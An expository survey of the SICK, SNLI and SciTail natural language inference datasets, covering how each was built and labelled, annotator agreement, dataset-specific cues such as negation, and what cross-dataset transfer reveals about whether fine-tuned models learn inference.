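# SNLI, SICK and SciTail as tests of whether fine-tuned language models have learned inference

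## What an entailment dataset tests and why models are moved between datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment when the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction when the two conflict, and neutral when the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Researchers used to call the task recognising textual entailment. Since the mid-2000s, they have gathered labelled sentence pairs into datasets, which they use to train language models and measure how well the models handle meaning.

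One premise can serve for all three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and a sample hypothesis for each label:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs could be puppies and there could be a stick, but the caption mentions neither.
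- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

These are everyday judgements, looser than logic. The third pair is a contradiction only because the reader assumes that both sentences describe the same photo. Otherwise, two dogs could be in a field while two other pets were on a couch somewhere else. The annotators were also allowed to use what they knew about the world, so "entailment" here means roughly what a sensible reader would conclude.

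The task appealed to researchers because it tests the understanding of meaning in isolation. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argue that a system can do well at it without solving any other hard machine learning problem. The system only has to pick a label, without writing text or searching a memory, but to pick correctly it must handle word meaning, quantifiers, tense, negation and what each phrase refers to.

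### The datasets

*A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014) introduced SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs made by rewriting short descriptions of pictures and videos by rule. Bowman and colleagues built the 570,152 pairs of SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) by showing photo captions to about 2,500 online workers, who wrote the hypotheses. Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SCITAIL*, built the SciTail dataset by turning school science questions and their answers into hypotheses and matching them with sentences from the web. Its 27,026 pairs have only two labels, entailment and neutral.

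Many experiments use a fourth dataset, MultiNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which Williams and colleagues modelled closely on SNLI. It holds about 433,000 pairs. As with SNLI, a worker saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. The premises come from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. The training pairs cover five of the genres and the test pairs cover all ten, so users can score a model separately on genres it has trained on ("matched" pairs) and on new genres ("mismatched" pairs). Further workers relabelled the test pairs, and all five labels were the same for 58.2% of MultiNLI pairs and 58.3% of SNLI pairs. New York University advises on the corpus's home page that users may treat the two as a single larger corpus for many purposes.

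### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and continues its training on labelled sentence pairs. The model predicts a label for each pair, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the correct label and adjusts the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its output) to make the correct label more probable. This repeats over the whole dataset, often several times. An encoder model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads both sentences and passes the result to a small added classifier with one output per label. Fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

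Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user describes the task in the model's input, either with an instruction only (zero-shot) or with solved examples as well (few-shot, typically 10 to 100 examples for GPT-3). *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and learning from examples in the prompt to an open-book one.

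The distinction between fine-tuning and prompting matters because half a million training pairs from one source can teach a model much more about that source than a dozen pairs in a prompt can. Brown and colleagues argued for prompting partly because the risk that a model exploits accidental patterns grows with the model's capacity and the narrowness of its training data. A recent result is consistent with this concern. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 85.0% with few-shot prompting to 92.5%, but its average on a group of harder NLI datasets fell from 64.8% to 59.6%.

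Fine-tuning does not always generalise worse. Ghosh and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on MultiNLI did better on different data than models given examples in the prompt, and that the two methods tied on artificial languages. They also warn that a model may have been trained on a public dataset during pretraining, in which case even its zero-shot score is weak evidence of how well it handles a task it has not seen before.

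### Why a high score on held-out pairs is ambiguous

The usual way to score a fine-tuned model is to train it on part of a dataset and test it on the rest, which gives its in-dataset accuracy. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models generally reach human level by this measure. The model has never seen the test pairs, so it cannot have memorised them, but it can still score well by learning patterns that result from how people made the dataset. Bowman and colleagues took care that no caption occurs in both the training and test parts of SNLI, but both parts draw on the same collection of captions and the same pool of workers, who followed the same instructions.

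*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) explains how a model can score well on a test set without learning inference. A worker asked to contradict "the man is sleeping" can simply insert "not", but seldom has reason to do so when writing an entailed sentence. Over thousands of pairs, "not" in the hypothesis becomes a good predictor of contradiction, and a random split leaves this correlation almost the same in the training and test parts. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" therefore gains accuracy on both parts, even though the rule is wrong, since "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping". A pattern that predicts labels because of how a dataset was created is a dataset-specific cue.

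Cues can also come from an individual writer's habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) added the writer's identity to BERT's input for each MultiNLI pair. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5%, so the writer's identity carries some information about the label. They then tested models on writers absent from the training data. In a question-answering dataset with only 84 writers, accuracy fell by as much as 23 points. In MultiNLI, with 380 writers, it fell in about half the splits, by under five points, and adding some of a writer's pairs to the training data changed little. Individual habits therefore seem to be a smaller problem in a large NLI dataset than habits most workers share, such as often using "not". Shared habits are harder to remove because they remain even when different people write the training and test pairs.

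The same difficulty arises in image classification. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules would classify these pictures correctly: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. Testing the network on more pictures with the same layout could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had relied on position.

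### What direct transfer can separate

Direct transfer means fine-tuning a model on a source NLI dataset, then testing it on a different target dataset without training it on the target. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) reason that if a model has learned to identify inferential relations in one dataset, it should also be able to identify them in another dataset for the same task.

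A model may score well on the dataset it was trained on because it has learned to infer in general or because it relies on cues specific to that dataset. If it has learned to infer, its accuracy on the target dataset should be close to that of a model trained on the target. (Its score on the source dataset is a worse comparison, because the target may be harder.) If it relies on dataset-specific cues, its accuracy should fall to the level those cues allow on the target, which is chance if they are unrelated to the labels there and below chance if they tend to predict the wrong labels.

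Real models probably do some of both, and a little arithmetic shows what the test can recover. Suppose a model infers the right label for a share *p* of the pairs and leans on a cue for the rest, where the cue gives the right label at a rate *q*. Then

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

A model can reach 90% in-dataset accuracy by inferring on 70% of pairs and using a cue that gives the right label on 67% of the rest (*q* = 0.67). Another can reach the same accuracy by inferring on only 20% of pairs and using a better cue (*q* = 0.875). If both are moved to a target dataset with three equally common labels where the cue is useless, *q* drops to one third. The model that mostly infers then scores 80%, and the one that mostly uses the cue scores 47%. If the cue works just as well in the target, both models stay at 90% and the test doesn't distinguish them.

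So the choice of target dataset matters a good deal. SNLI and MultiNLI were collected in the same way and share at least some cues. Williams and colleagues found that 48% of MultiNLI pairs containing a negation are labeled contradiction, against about a third of pairs overall, and they note a similar tendency in SNLI. A model that learns this cue on one of these datasets can still partly rely on it on the other. SciTail is a harder test in this respect, because nobody wrote its web sentences or exam questions with entailment in mind.

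A good transfer score on one dataset is also weak evidence of how a model will do on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of openly available language models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 pairs from SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MultiNLI and 76.8% on SciTail, but 49.7% on PAWS, whose paired sentences share nearly all their words and where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then controlled for in-dataset accuracy and tested whether a model that did better than expected on one target also did so on another. The relation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and for the same two targets it could differ in sign between models.

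### Other reasons for a fall

The arithmetic above assumes that labels mean the same thing in both datasets, that they are correct, and that inference is equally hard in each. Any of these assumptions could be false, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that a model uses cues.

Datasets can follow different label conventions, the rules annotators use to choose a label. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences must describe the same event, and neutral if they may describe two different boats. A model that learned one convention will lose points under the other even if its reasoning is flawless. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a BERT model on SNLI that scored 90.4% on held-out SNLI pairs but 56.9% on SICK. Its errors suggested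 to them that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the one used in logic. Some of the 33.5-point difference therefore reflects disagreement between the two datasets' annotators, but we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

Wrong labels are another cause of low scores on a new dataset, because a model learns the errors in the source dataset and loses marks for correct answers where the target dataset is wrong. Bowman and colleagues had four further workers label about a tenth of the SNLI pairs. In 6.8% of cases the majority chose a different label from the one the writer had intended, and in another 2.0% no label got three of the five votes. Not all of these are mistakes, since some pairs are debatable. But most of the training pairs had no such check and carry only the writer's label.

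The third possibility is new subject matter. Photo captions describe concrete scenes, and large parts of English rarely appear in them. Williams and colleagues found modal verbs such as "should" in 28% of MultiNLI development pairs and verbs of belief such as "think" in 19%, against under 1% for each in SNLI. A model could therefore infer well from descriptions of scenes and still make mistakes on sentences about what people believe or should do.

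Comparing MultiNLI's matched and mismatched genres gives a rough idea of how much accuracy models lose on unfamiliar subject matter when the collection method stays the same. Early models lost very little. ESIM, a neural network from before BERT, was trained on the five training genres and scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched ones. The same model scored only 60.7% on SNLI, where a version trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. Subject matter seems a poor explanation for this 26-point gap, since SNLI's captions are arguably just another genre, and an easy one. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who were surprised to find similar drops in most of the models they tested, raised the possibility that SNLI and MultiNLI contain different cues despite being collected in the same way.

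## SICK and SNLI: two datasets made from image captions

SICK and SNLI both start from short, plain descriptions of everyday scenes. Their makers used different methods to turn the descriptions into labelled sentence pairs, and this affects what a model can learn from each dataset.

Most of the descriptions are captions that crowd workers wrote for photos on Flickr. SICK uses a collection called Flickr8k, which has five captions per photo. The *Dataset Card for SNLI*, from the dataset host Hugging Face, lists the Flickr groups that supplied the photos, including "Dogs in Action", "Outdoor Activities" and "Wild-Child (Kids in Action)". *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, by Young, Lai and colleagues, extended Flickr8k into Flickr30k, which has 158,915 captions for 31,783 photos. SNLI takes its premises from Flickr30k, so some captions may be the source of sentences in both datasets.

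### The purpose of SICK

SICK's makers wanted to test a family of models that was popular in the early 2010s. A distributional model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that summarises which other words it tends to appear near. "Cat" and "dog" get similar vectors because people use them in similar contexts. A compositional distributional model goes further and combines the vectors of single words into one vector for a whole sentence. The simplest way to do this is to add them up:

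*v*(sentence) = *v*(word 1) + *v*(word 2) + … + *v*(word *n*)

Adding word vectors ignores word order, so "The turtle is following the fish" and "The fish is following the turtle" get the same vector, even though the animals have swapped roles. To test whether a model combines word meanings better than this, researchers need many sentence pairs that share most of their words and whose meaning depends on how those words are combined.

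In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) explain why existing datasets did not meet this need. Those designed for compositional models had a few hundred very short sentences with a fixed structure. The larger entailment datasets tested too many other things, such as recognising names and idioms or knowing facts about the world. SICK's makers kept general knowledge about kinds of things, such as that a bride and groom form a couple, but left out knowledge about particular people and places, such as who the president of the United States is.

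### How SICK's makers built the pairs

The team picked 750 Flickr8k photos at random and took two captions for each. They added 750 pairs of sentences describing short video clips, from a dataset that an earlier competition on sentence similarity had used. This gave 1,500 pairs of descriptions, which the team processed in three steps:

1. **Simplifying.** They removed or simplified anything they did not want to test, including names, dates, numbers and multiword expressions. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, add modal verbs and expressions of time to the list. Captions that were only fragments became full sentences with a verb.
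2. **Rewriting.** From each simplified sentence they made up to three new ones: one with a similar meaning, one that contradicted it or at least contrasted strongly with it, and one that used mostly the same words to describe something different. They skipped the last kind where it would have produced nonsense. A native speaker removed ungrammatical results.
3. **Pairing.** They paired the two simplified sentences with each other, and each of them with all the rewritten ones.

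Marelli and colleagues show these steps for two descriptions of a turtle:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A sea turtle is hunting for fish | The turtle followed the fish |
| Simplified | A sea turtle is hunting for fish | The turtle is following the fish |
| Similar meaning | A sea turtle is hunting for food | The turtle is following the red fish |
| Contradiction or contrast | A sea turtle is not hunting for fish | The turtle isn't following the fish |
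| Same words, different meaning | A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea | The fish is following the turtle |

The two simplified sentences make one pair, and each also combines with each of the six rewritten sentences, for 13 pairs in all. At that rate, 1,500 pairs of descriptions would yield 19,500 sentence pairs, so the finished dataset holds only about half of the possible combinations. The team also added pairs of unrelated sentences by drawing sentences at random from different pairs.

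Examples from the dataset and its documentation illustrate the main kinds of rewriting:

- changing active sentences into passive ones, or the reverse
- replacing a word with a broader, narrower or similar one ("fish" and "food", "person" and "man")
- adding a modifier ("the fish" and "the red fish")
- adding a negation ("is hunting" and "is not hunting")
- replacing a word with its opposite (a horse "near a red barrel" and "far from a red barrel")
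- rearranging the words, so that children who "are making snow angels" turn into "Two angels are making snow on the lying children"

Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *The SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) dataset for relatedness and entailment*, released a version of the data that records the rule used to create each pair, so a researcher can test a model on each kind of pair separately.

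One pair shows how far SICK's sentences can move from the original caption. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for sick* gives the caption as "A group of children playing in a yard, a man in the background." In the first sentence based on it, the children are "kids" and "an old man is standing in the background", while in the second they are "boys" and the man's age isn't given. The workers labelled the pair neutral in both directions. The first sentence doesn't entail the second because the kids may not all be boys, and the second doesn't entail the first because the man may not be old.

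### How workers labelled SICK

Crowd workers chose the labels, which were not determined by the rewriting rules. They judged the finished pairs without knowing where the sentences came from. According to Kalouli and colleagues, the workers had a short example of each relation and no detailed guidelines.

Ten people judged each pair, five in each order of the two sentences. Order matters because entailment may hold in only one direction. If a turtle is following the red fish, it is following the fish, but a turtle that is following the fish may not be following a red one. The majority vote became the label. Under the strict definitions that Marelli and colleagues gave users of the dataset, one sentence entails another if the second cannot be false when the first is true, and contradicts it if the second is false whenever the first is true. The workers who judged the pairs were untrained and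 had one example per label, so they may well have applied looser standards.

The same workers also rated how closely the two sentences were related in meaning, from 1 to 5, and the average of the ten ratings became the pair's relatedness score. Two sentences about motorbike tricks in a black jacket, one with "a person" and the other with "a man", score 4.9. The sentence about snow angels and its rearranged version score 2.9. "A man is jumping into an empty pool" and "There is no biker jumping in the air" score 1.6.

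Relatedness is a different matter from entailment, since a sentence and its negation are closely related and cannot both be true. In SICK, though, the two go together quite strongly. Adding up the counts that Marelli and colleagues give for the training and test parts yields this table:

| Relatedness score | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to below 2 | 1 | 922 | 0 | 923 |
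| 2 to below 3 | 2 | 1,253 | 118 | 1,373 |
| 3 to below 4 | 136 | 2,742 | 994 | 3,872 |
| 4 to 5 | 2,682 | 678 | 312 | 3,672 |
| Total | 2,821 | 5,595 | 1,424 | 9,840 |

About 95% of the entailed pairs have a relatedness score of 4 or higher, compared with 12% of the neutral ones. Using only these scores to label test pairs "entailment" from 4 upwards and "neutral" below gives the right answer 77.5% of the time, even though it never identifies a contradiction. So a model that is good at judging similarity can do well on SICK's entailment labels.

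In SICK, 57% of pairs are neutral, 29% are entailment and 14% are contradiction. The large neutral share probably results from how the sentences were paired. In the turtle example, nine of the 13 pairs either combine sentences from two different descriptions or pair a sentence with its rearranged version. In most such pairs, the truth of one sentence need not determine whether the other is true. Only two of the 13 pair a sentence with its own negation.

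The team split the pairs almost equally into 4,934 for training and 4,906 for testing, with nearly the same label shares in both. The version on Hugging Face sets aside 495 of the training pairs for validation, which leaves 4,439. The three parts add up to 9,840, the total in the release, but Kalouli and colleagues, who relabelled the whole dataset because they found many labels unreliable, give 9,927.

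### SemEval-2014 Task 1

SICK was first used on a large scale in SemEval, a series of competitions in which organisers publish a task with data and research teams submit their systems' predictions. Task 1 of SemEval 2014 had two parts, predicting the relatedness score and the entailment label. Of the 21 teams that took part, 18 entered the entailment part.

The best system, from the Illinois-LH team, labelled 84.6% of the test pairs correctly. The median was 77.1% and the lowest score was 48.7%. Always answering "neutral" gave 56.7%, and a baseline that only measured how many words the sentences shared gave 56.2%. Bowman and colleagues cite 84% agreement among SICK's annotators and regard it as an approximate ceiling for models, which the best system reached within months of the dataset's release.

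These scores are poor evidence that the systems composed meanings well. UNAL-NLP, which came third, reached 83.1% without using composition, while haLF, which used only composition, scored 69.4%. The best systems combined compositional features with others, such as word overlap and lists of related words.

Several teams had also noticed regularities in the way SICK was made. The Illinois-LH team detected 86.4% of the contradictions just by checking for negative words such as "not". That figure doesn't count false alarms, so we can't tell from it how many neutral pairs also contain a negative word. SICK's makers had often created contradicting sentences by adding a negation, and Marelli and colleagues concede that the trick would have failed if they had also added negations to some of the rearranged sentences. Word overlap and antonyms together identified 83.6% of the neutral pairs and 82.6%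 of the entailed ones. One team submitted a secondary run that used a non-linguistic feature, the order of the sentences' ID numbers.

SICK was also easier than the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, an earlier series of competitions with sentences from more varied sources. In the first five RTE challenges, the median accuracy was between 56% and 62%. The first three had only two labels, which makes a guess more likely to be right, so the difference in difficulty is probably larger than the difference in scores. Marelli and colleagues attribute SICK's lower difficulty to its controlled sentences and purely linguistic problems.

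In a later analysis, *SICK through the SemEval glasses*, Bentivogli, Bernardi and colleagues changed the proportions of the different types of pair and found that this affected many systems' performance. Systems also did worse on sentences with added complications in wording and syntax, which did not affect human judgements. More compositional systems seemed less affected by the changed proportions, but the researchers said this needed further confirmation.

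### How workers wrote SNLI

Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, names SICK as the dataset that inspired SNLI. The main problem with SICK was that it had fewer than 5,000 training pairs, too few for the neural networks of the time. The RTE datasets were even smaller, with under a thousand examples each. Another dataset had millions of entailment pairs, but a program had labelled all of them, with many errors. Bowman and colleagues also objected that SICK's partly automatic construction had introduced accidental patterns. They wanted half a million pairs, with every sentence written by a person.

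SNLI uses Flickr30k captions as premises, without SICK's simplifying step. The captions suited the purpose because crowd workers had written them to describe what was visible. A photographer's own caption might be "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", which leaves little to infer from. About 4,000 training pairs come from a pilot study that used VisualGenome captions instead. Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* notes that these pairs' IDs begin with "vg_", so users can remove them.

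Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, saw a caption without its photo. They wrote three alternative captions: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

Here are some of the results:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two women are embracing while holding to go packages. | Two woman are holding packages. | Entailment |
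| Two women are embracing while holding to go packages. | The sisters are hugging goodbye while holding to go packages after just eating lunch. | Neutral |
| A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane. | A person is training his horse for a competition. | Neutral |
| A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is sleeping | Contradiction |
| A man speaking or singing into a microphone while playing the piano. | A man is performing surgery on a giraffe while singing. | Contradiction |

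The entailed sentence leaves out a detail from the caption, and the neutral ones add details that the caption neither confirms nor rules out, such as the women being sisters. The workers wrote the contradictions by inventing a different activity. They could do all of this without thinking about grammar or logic, and such habits produce cues specific to the dataset.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues report in the slides for their talk, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, that they updated the workers' FAQ about ten times to discourage overly regular writing. The FAQ prohibited, for example, reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done. The team discarded about 100 defective pairs and caught about 20 cases of fraud. Workers earned 10 to 50 cents per task, according to Hugging Face.

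This pay gave the workers little reason to write at length, and the instructions set no minimum. Premises average 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and hypotheses 8.3, with the most common length around seven words. The workers could also write noun phrases instead of full sentences, as caption writers often do. An automatic parser classified 74.0% of the premises and 88.9% of the hypotheses as full sentences.

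Because every worker wrote one hypothesis per label, the labels are almost perfectly balanced. Potts (2020), in a notebook for a Stanford course, counted 183,416 entailment, 182,764 neutral and 183,187 contradiction pairs among the 550,152 training pairs. The other 785 have no label because the people who checked them could not agree. The development and test sets, which have 10,000 pairs each, also include unlabeled pairs. Hugging Face's version marks unlabeled pairs with −1, and users have to remove them before training or scoring a model.

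### How far SNLI's annotators agreed

In SNLI, workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label they already had. Four other workers later checked each of about 57,000 pairs, including the entire development and test parts. Counting the writer's own label, each of these pairs has five votes.

The researchers first admitted any worker with a very good record. They still found people guessing at random, so they deleted that work and restricted the task to about 30 trusted workers. These workers could earn a one-dollar bonus for agreeing with the researchers' own labels on 250 pairs scattered through the task.

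The vote was unanimous on 58.3% of pairs, and on another 32.9% a majority of three or four votes agreed with the writer. The hypothesis "Two woman are holding packages", for example, received four votes for entailment and one for neutral. Votes were more divided on the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

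Percentages like these make annotators look more reliable than they are, since people who guess will also agree some of the time. Bowman and colleagues therefore report Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the probability that two randomly chosen annotators of the same pair gave it the same label, averaged over all pairs. *P*ₑ is the probability that they would agree if each picked labels at random in the proportions in which the labels occur overall. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

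The two examples above show how to calculate *P*. There are ten ways to choose two of five annotators. For the packages, the four people who chose entailment form six agreeing couples, so the pair contributes 0.6. For the fairy costume, only the three who chose neutral agree, and they form three couples, so the pair contributes 0.3. A unanimous pair contributes 1.

SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so chance agreement is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. With the reported kappa of 0.70, the observed agreement *P* is 1/3 + 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.80, so two annotators chosen at random agree on about four pairs in five.

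Agreement was highest for contradiction (0.77), slightly lower for entailment (0.72) and lowest for neutral (0.60). Neutral lies between the other two labels, so a reader who finds a guess very likely will call it entailment, and one who finds it far-fetched may call it contradiction. Errors on neutral pairs are therefore weaker evidence against a model than errors on contradictions.

Individual annotators' votes matched SNLI's final label 89.0% of the time. The BERT model that scored 90.4% on SNLI in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's transfer experiment therefore agrees with the majority slightly more often than a typical annotator does, even though annotators' own votes count towards the majority. Above roughly 90%, further gains on SNLI may largely reflect better prediction of how these workers vote on debatable pairs.

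### What the sentences contain

Neither dataset covers much language outside scene descriptions. SICK's makers deliberately removed some material, and *The SICK Dataset* (Bentivogli, Menini and Zamparelli, 2026) still describes it as a benchmark without idioms, names or telegraphic language (text that leaves out small words, as headlines do). Nobody removed anything comparable from SNLI, but Bowman found that it also lacked reasoning about time and the beliefs and opinions that captions seldom mention.

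Bowman examined 100 random SNLI test pairs by hand and judged that 47 required common-sense knowledge beyond the meanings of single words. To infer "A girl is playing in snow" from "A girl makes a snow angel", for example, a reader has to know how people make snow angels. In 28 pairs, a word in one sentence entailed or contradicted a word in the other, as "duck" entails "bird". Only two pairs contained an idiom, so SICK's makers would have lost little by allowing idioms, at least in captions.

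Only one of the 100 SNLI pairs had a hypothesis that contradicted the premise by adding a negation. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as about 5%. In SICK, contradictions with a negative word make up about 12% of all pairs (86.4% of the 14% that are contradictions). Training on SICK therefore includes many contradictions such as "is hunting" and "is not hunting", while the contradictions in SNLI mostly describe someone doing something else entirely.

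The datasets also differ in their use of sentences with the roles reversed. SICK's makers produced these by rule, but people describing a photo have little reason to write them. Bowman and colleagues found that all their early SNLI models failed on the premise "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" with the hypothesis "A soup bowl prepares a woman". The workers had usually kept the same subject in both sentences, and the models had learned this pattern.

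The table compares the two datasets. They describe similar scenes but differ in who wrote the second sentence of each pair and why.

| | SICK | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2014 | 2015 |
| Subject matter | Everyday scenes from photos and short videos | Everyday scenes from photos |
| Who wrote the second sentence | The dataset's makers, mostly by rewriting descriptions according to rules | Crowd workers, in their own words |
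| Why they wrote it | To change the wording or meaning in a controlled way | To fit a label: true, possibly true or false |
| Source of the label | Majority vote on the finished pair | The writer's intention, with a majority vote for about a tenth of the pairs |
| Number of pairs | 9,840 | 570,152 |
| Entailment / neutral / contradiction | 29% / 57% / 14% | About a third each |
| Training / development / test pairs | 4,439 / 495 / 4,906 | 550,152 / 10,000 / 10,000 |
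| Agreement | 84% between annotators | Fleiss's kappa 0.70; 58.3% of checked pairs unanimous |
| Additional score | Relatedness, from 1 to 5 | None |

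## SciTail: exam questions paired with sentences from the web

People wrote or rewrote the sentences in SICK and SNLI to make entailment pairs, and their methods left patterns in the data. Khot and colleagues wanted pairs in which both sentences already existed for other reasons, and they found them in the task of answering multiple-choice science questions. A program for this task can search a large body of text for sentences related to the question, then check whether any of them supports one of the answers. This check is an entailment judgement, with the retrieved sentence as the premise and the question joined to an answer as the hypothesis. SciTail contains only these judgements, so researchers can test a model on them without also testing its search.

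### From question to sentence pair

One fourth-grade question asks how a plant's stems transport water to its other parts. The wrong answers include "by using photosynthesis", and the correct one is "through a system of tubes". The team rewrote each question by hand as a statement with a blank, then filled in the correct answer. For this question, the resulting hypothesis is "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes."

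The team then searched for premises, using the words of the question and its answer as the query. They took the 40 best matches from 280 gigabytes of web text and 80,000 sentences from more specialised sources. One match for the stem question describes water moving through a tree "in thin, hollow tubes in the xylem, or wood tissue", which supports the hypothesis. Another is an instruction to "insert stem into tubing while stem is submerged in a pan of water", which doesn't. Both mention stems, water and tubes or tubing, so a model can't separate them just by looking for those words.

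Crowd workers saw a question with its correct answer and ten of the matched sentences at a time, and decided whether each sentence supported the answer completely, supported it partially or was unrelated. The team labelled sentences with complete support as entailment and unrelated ones as neutral. They discarded sentences with partial support, along with any on which fewer than four of the five workers agreed. A pilot had also offered "contradicts" as an option, but the team dropped it because contradictions were so rare. This is unsurprising, since the search looked for sentences resembling a true statement, and few web pages contradict school science.

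Because the hypotheses are made only from correct answers, nearly all of them are true. One hypothesis is that cutting down forests leads to longer droughts, because trees add water vapour to the air. Its premise is that during droughts "trees died and prairie plants took over", which doesn't establish what causes droughts, so the label is neutral. A model that judges whether the hypothesis is true, instead of whether the premise supports it, will get this pair wrong. SNLI doesn't have this problem, because nobody can know from general knowledge what a stranger's photo shows.

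The finished dataset has 27,026 pairs from 1,834 questions:

| | Questions | Pairs | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,542 | 23,596 | 8,602 | 14,994 |
| Development | 121 | 1,304 | 657 | 647 |
| Test | 171 | 2,126 | 842 | 1,284 |
| Total | 1,834 | 27,026 | 10,101 | 16,925 |

All pairs from one question are in the same part, so a model never meets a test question's hypothesis during training.

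### The sentences left out

The workers judged 115,564 sentences for 3,234 questions, but most of these sentences are not in the dataset. The team dropped the 43.3% of questions for which no sentence gave complete support. The remaining questions had 60,818 sentences, of which 16.6% became entailment pairs and 27.8% neutral pairs. The team excluded the other 55.6% because they gave only partial support or the workers disagreed about them.

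A typical discarded sentence, "Our Sun and other stars are in the plasma state," was paired with the hypothesis that plasma makes up the sun, other stars, lightning and the northern lights. The sentence supports only the part about the sun and stars. Recognizing that partial support is not enough is a large part of what makes entailment difficult, and SciTail's filter removes many of the cases that would test it. A model only has to tell clear support from clear irrelevance, so a high score on SciTail doesn't mean that it could reliably judge the sentences a search engine returns.

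Khot and colleagues discarded these cases because they wanted to capture reasoning that is obvious to a layperson. Researchers can still find them in the full list of annotated sentences, which includes the number of votes for each option. The list is available from *SciTail Dataset* (2017), the download page of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where the team worked.

Some of the surviving labels are debatable. In *End-Task Oriented Textual Entailment via Deep Explorations of Inter-Sentence Interactions*, Yin, Schütze and Roth (2018) list pairs that their model got wrong. One premise mentions "animals with a vertebral column or backbone and animals without one", and the workers decided that this entails "Backbone is another name for the vertebral column." The word "or" can introduce a synonym or an alternative, so the premise alone doesn't establish that the two terms mean the same thing.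 In another pair, the premise gives the newton as the unit of force, and the hypothesis gives it as the unit of weight. The label is neutral, but a reader who knows that weight is a force would probably choose entailment. SciTail's label convention seems to allow less background knowledge here than that reader would use.

### What SciTail tests that captions do not

SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis while looking at the premise, and usually kept its subject. SciTail's premises come from people who had never seen the hypotheses, so a premise may state the same fact in different words, in a different order and among unrelated details. A model has to find the relevant part and ignore the rest. For example, the hypothesis "When waves of two different frequencies interfere, beating occurs" is paired with a premise that defines beats as fluctuations in the intensity of a sound. The premise also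 includes the details that the fluctuations are periodic and that the two frequencies are very similar.

The premises are also longer, averaging between 10 and 11 words, not counting very common words such as "the", compared with about seven in SNLI and five in SICK. Khot and colleagues ran a program that extracts simple statements of who did what. It found none in 14.2% of SciTail's test premises, compared with 7.4% of SNLI's, which suggests that the web sentences are harder to analyse. The web sentences are about school science, so they cover causes, definitions and general laws, which photo captions seldom mention.

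However, the two sentences of a pair are less independent than this suggests. Only 185 of the 1,834 questions come from real fourth- and eighth-grade exams. The other 1,649 come from SciQ, which Welbl, Liu and Gardner built with 175 Mechanical Turk workers (*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, 2017). Each worker read up to three paragraphs from science textbooks, chose one and wrote a question that it answered. So crowd workers shaped most of SciTail's hypotheses, as they did SNLI's. But SciQ's workers had no entailment label to aim for, so they had no reason to use one wording for entailment and another for neutral.

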